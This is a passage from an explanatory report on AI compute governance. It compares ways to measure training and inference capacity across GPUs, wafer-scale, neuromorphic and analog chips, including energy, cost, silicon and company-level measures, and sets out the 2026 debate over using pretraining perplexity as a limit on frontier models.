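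The usual estimate of two operations per parameter would give 740 million operations per token for this model, about four times the 190 million it needs after the extra training. Even the lower figure depends on whether each addition or subtraction counts as one operation or two, as with BitNet. NeuroBench would class the work as multiply-accumulates because Loihi 2 can send "graded" spikes, which *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) describes as carrying an amplitude. But the weights are all −1, 0 or +1 apart from a shared scale, so the chip needs only additions and subtractions.

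SpiNNaker2 can both train and run models, but only small ones so far. Researchers have used it to train spiking networks by sending error signals between neurons as events, which took 31 percent as much energy per training step as a consumer GPU. The largest SpiNNaker2 machine, in Dresden, has about 35,000 chips, with a combined theoretical peak of 2 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second, about the same as 100 H100s. At that speed, the machine would take 19 months to reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The software for running jobs across the whole machine is still in development.

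NorthPole runs larger models than other neuromorphic chips, but it can't train them. DeBole and colleagues fit an 8-billion-parameter model onto 84 cards and worked out how to spread a 120-billion-parameter model over 440. A rack runs three copies of the smaller model. If each copy serves 28 users at 2.8 milliseconds per token, the rack produces 30,000 tokens per second, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by the model method. A developer who used such racks to generate training data would need to run about 660 of them for a year to add 10²⁵ operations to a model's training count.

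## Measures that do not depend on the type of chip

A regulator that can't count operations on an unfamiliar chip could instead measure finished work, energy, money or silicon. It could also stop measuring computing and look at companies, or at what their models can do. Someone must be able to check each measure, and a change of chip can still distort several of them.

### H100-equivalents and reference workloads

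Treaty proposals often limit how much computing capacity anyone can hold without inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten cover eight treaty proposals. Four name a threshold of some kind, and three of those limit capacity: the draft superintelligence treaty, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The conversions to H100s below assume dense 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Ban starts at |
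| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 16 H100s | no capacity limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ operations per second (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ (about 100,000 H100s) |

Measuring compute in H100s instead of operations per second still requires someone to convert other chips into H100s. If inspectors do this by dividing export ratings, Cerebras's WSE-3 counts as 15.8 H100s at its likely dense speed, which would keep one wafer just under the draft treaty's limit. At its advertised speed, it counts as 126. Even an ordinary GPU, the Blackwell Ultra, counts as 3.8 H100s by its export rating and 2.5 by its 8-bit speed.

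Inspectors could instead time every chip on the same job, called a reference workload, and express the result in H100s. An analog chip that produces acceptable text at half an H100's speed would count as half an H100. This helps with unfamiliar chips because nobody has to define an operation or a bit length. The chip industry already has tests like this. MLPerf, for example, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given accuracy.

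But the result depends heavily on the job. In IBM's test, each NorthPole card generated about 1,770 tokens per second. An H100 generated about 410 when it served one request at a time and 3,350 when it served 16.

| Basis of comparison | One NorthPole card, in H100s |
| --- | --- |
| Export rating | 0.11 |
| Generating text, H100 serving 16 requests at once | 0.53 |
| Generating text, H100 serving one request | about 4 |
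| Training | 0 |

All four figures are defensible, so a treaty would need to specify at least one standard workload for training and another for serving models, with a minimum accuracy for each. Some chips, such as Taalas's HC1, can't run a standard workload.

Any laboratory that has the chip can do the timing, but a maker who wants a low rating has an incentive to supply slow software, so the result is only a lower bound on what the chip can do. Reference workloads also go out of date. MLPerf has replaced its models several times, and a treaty that replaced its workloads would change every chip's rating and could push some owners over the limit without their buying anything.

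Forecasters can learn little from a trend in GPU speeds about how fast other designs will improve. They could keep a separate scaling model for each class of chip, recording what currently limits that class in design, manufacturing and use. For Groq's design the main limit might be the cost and density of SRAM, and for GPUs it might be low utilisation. They would then estimate how much capacity would grow if engineers removed that limit.

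This is a sensible way to get early warning of a new class of chip, but it doesn't provide a legal unit. A government that wants to cap total capacity must still add wafers and GPUs together, which brings back the conversion problem. Most of the newer classes also have only one or two makers and a few product generations, so there is little data for fitting a model.

### Energy

Utilities already meter electricity, so an inspector can check energy use without trusting the developer or knowing anything about the chips. Working out how much computing was done with that energy is much harder. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that different devices can use different amounts of power for the same computations.

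Suppose a regulator wants an energy limit that matches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An H100 draws about 700 watts and does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 40 percent utilisation. The limit, ignoring cooling, is:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) × 700 = 1.75 × 10¹³ joules, or about 4.9 gigawatt-hours

Suppose two developers each train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, one on H100s and the other on a new chip that uses a tenth of the energy per operation.

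| | H100s | Efficient chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Energy | 9.7 gigawatt-hours | 0.97 gigawatt-hours |
| Over 10²⁵ operations? | yes | yes |
| Over 4.9 gigawatt-hours? | yes | no |

The operation count is the same for both runs, but the second falls below the energy limit. Its developer could do 10²⁶ operations, enough to reach the American thresholds, before reaching the European energy limit. The energy limit can also apply too early. A WSE-3 uses about 2.3 times as much power as an H100 for the same dense speed, so at equal utilisation its owner would reach the limit after 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

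Casper and colleagues call the operation count "unambiguous" in this situation. That description is right for digital chips once the regulator has defined the unit, but it is too strong for an analog circuit that solves equations in one physical step.

Energy use helps more with finding data centres than with measuring their work. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. At 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

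These sizes assume chips about as efficient as the H100. With chips that used a tenth of the energy, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 1 megawatt and look like a site with 1,000 H100s. Electricity records don't solve this, because even a steady 10-megawatt load could be a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital campus.

### Money

Auditors can check spending against invoices and bank records, whatever chips the money paid for. Cost is also useful for measuring work that a developer buys from others, such as another company's model outputs, because the developer knows the price but often has to guess the operation count.

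Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would bring a developer under the rules. A developer can lower one figure by raising the other. Paying people to write data, for example, costs more than generating it by machine but avoids the large amount of computing that generation takes.

New York's first law required a model to pass both thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, so a model trained on cheaper chips could fall outside it. At 40 percent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million and the law applies. On a chip that halves the cost per operation, the same run costs $70 million and is exempt. If passing either threshold were enough, the law would still cover this run because of its operation count.

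A cost threshold also needs rules about which costs to include. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of another DeepSeek model that helped to train it. They would count everything a developer spent on computing and data to develop the final system, with exemptions for free public resources and for work that only reduces risk. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report.

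The rules would also have to specify how to price the use of chips that a company designs for itself. Google doesn't rent its TPUs from anyone, so its training cost could be based on the market rent, the cost of making the chips, or something in between.

### Silicon

Regulators could also count wafers, transistors or memory stacks at the factories. This is attractive because few companies make the parts. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make all HBM, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. US officials already rely on this concentration by requiring foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence.

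Investigators can also use production figures to estimate the most capacity anyone could be hiding. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the others too. That would leave about a million chips untraced, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster.

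A regulator can't determine how much computing a chip can do from its silicon area. A WSE-3 has the area of about 57 H200 processors but the dense speed of about 16, because so much of its area is memory. An HC1 is about as large as an H200 processor but can't train anything. Counting HBM stacks misses both chips, since neither uses HBM.

Older factories could weaken the measure more seriously. Many analog and in-memory designs need no HBM or extreme-ultraviolet lithography. The Princeton chip was made on a 65-nanometre process and GSI's previous chip on a 28-nanometre one. Factories in many countries run similar processes, mostly to make chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about AI from counting wafers there, so they would have to look at the designs.

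IBM's HERMES core shows that old manufacturing processes can achieve competitive performance density, at least on paper. IBM made it with a 14-nanometre process, which doesn't need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. At 8 bits, the core has about two-thirds of the H200's performance density, though a complete chip would have a lower density and less precise results.

For now, analog chips mostly threaten the accuracy of inference capacity estimates, because they are not yet practical for training large models. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, though secret production would become easier if dangerous models needed less computing. Secret factories matter less for chips made with older processes, because existing factories operate openly and an AI chip could go unnoticed among the millions of other products they make.

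### Companies instead of models

A rule can also apply to a whole company. Casper and colleagues mention this as a possible way to handle near-identical models but leave the details to others. Their reason is that two versions may differ only by a little fine-tuning, so assessing each separately would be wasteful.

California and New York already make partial use of a measure that doesn't depend on the type of chip, which is annual revenue as reported in audited accounts. Their heaviest duties fall only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. However, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. The revenue test therefore only narrows the group of developers that the operation count identifies, and can't make up for a count that misses a model.

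A threshold based on revenue alone would exclude a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell and include large companies that do no AI development. Research spending would be a better basis. A developer could split itself into several firms to stay below either threshold, so Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as one developer.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish three other things: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power among different uses. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

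The first two measures don't depend on the type of chip. The third is a share, so it works without a chip rating as long as all the chips are the same. A company that trains on GPUs and serves customers on wafer-scale chips would need a common unit to calculate the shares of its computing that went to training and serving.

### Measuring capability, and the argument over perplexity

The most direct approach is to test the models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and an evaluator can run the same tests whether a model was trained on GPUs or optical chips. Tests can miss abilities that a model doesn't show, and evaluators can run them only after a developer has trained the model.

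In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI proposed a simpler measure, based on how well a language model predicts text. The model gives every possible next token a probability. An evaluator takes text the model hasn't seen and looks up the probability it gave to each token that really came next. If that probability is always one half, the model's perplexity is 2, and if it is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

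In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published these scores for the company's models and argued that progress in prediction drives most surprising new abilities. He proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural.

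The limit would be urgent if the recent trend continued. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The scores cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement.

On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. They also called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen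 to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

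The evidence supports the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar perplexity scores, although they were released almost three years apart.

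In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

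The second objection, that developers could game the measure, is also fair. A developer who wants to stay within a limit needs a worse score, which is easy to arrange. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but might not notice subtler ones without reading the training code and data.

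Scores can also differ without any cheating. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although the predictions are equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem.

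Changing the chip doesn't affect the perplexity of an ordinary language model, apart from a little noise if the chip is analog. But it could indirectly make perplexity less useful in two ways. Fast inference chips make it easier to generate the outputs that reinforcement learning needs, and perplexity doesn't capture the results of that training. Analog chips may also encourage the use of diffusion models, which typically have no exact next-token probability, so evaluators can usually calculate only a bound on how well they predict text.

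Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as part of a larger set of limits. They worry most about an overhang, in which companies could keep improving their training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it. They would therefore also restrict research on training methods.

### Operation counts as a first filter

The case for keeping operation counts is that they are only needed to identify which models deserve a closer look. Casper and colleagues quote Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's argument that compute tracks capability and risk, and that outsiders can verify how much was used. A developer can also calculate the operations in a planned run from the numbers of parameters and tokens, months before there is a model to test or a perplexity to measure.

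Compute counts used as a first filter do not need to be precise. The four treaty proposals with training thresholds would start a ban at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A factor-of-two error from an awkward number format is small compared with that thousandfold range.

Critics can reply that a filter's mistakes are hard to correct, because nobody looks closely at the models that pass through it. Those models will become more capable because, as Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, below the European threshold. Reviewing the threshold every few months, as Casper and colleagues suggest, would help, but each cut would also cover more small developers.

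Compute is also hardest for outsiders to verify on new chips. A developer with analog hardware can often calculate a good count with the model-based formula, but an inspector has no familiar meter or chip rating to check it against. Spending and capability tests are useful additional triggers here because an auditor can check both without understanding the chip. Meeting any one test should be enough to prompt a closer look at the developer. If a model had to meet all of them, as in New York's first law, each added test would give developers another way to avoid review.
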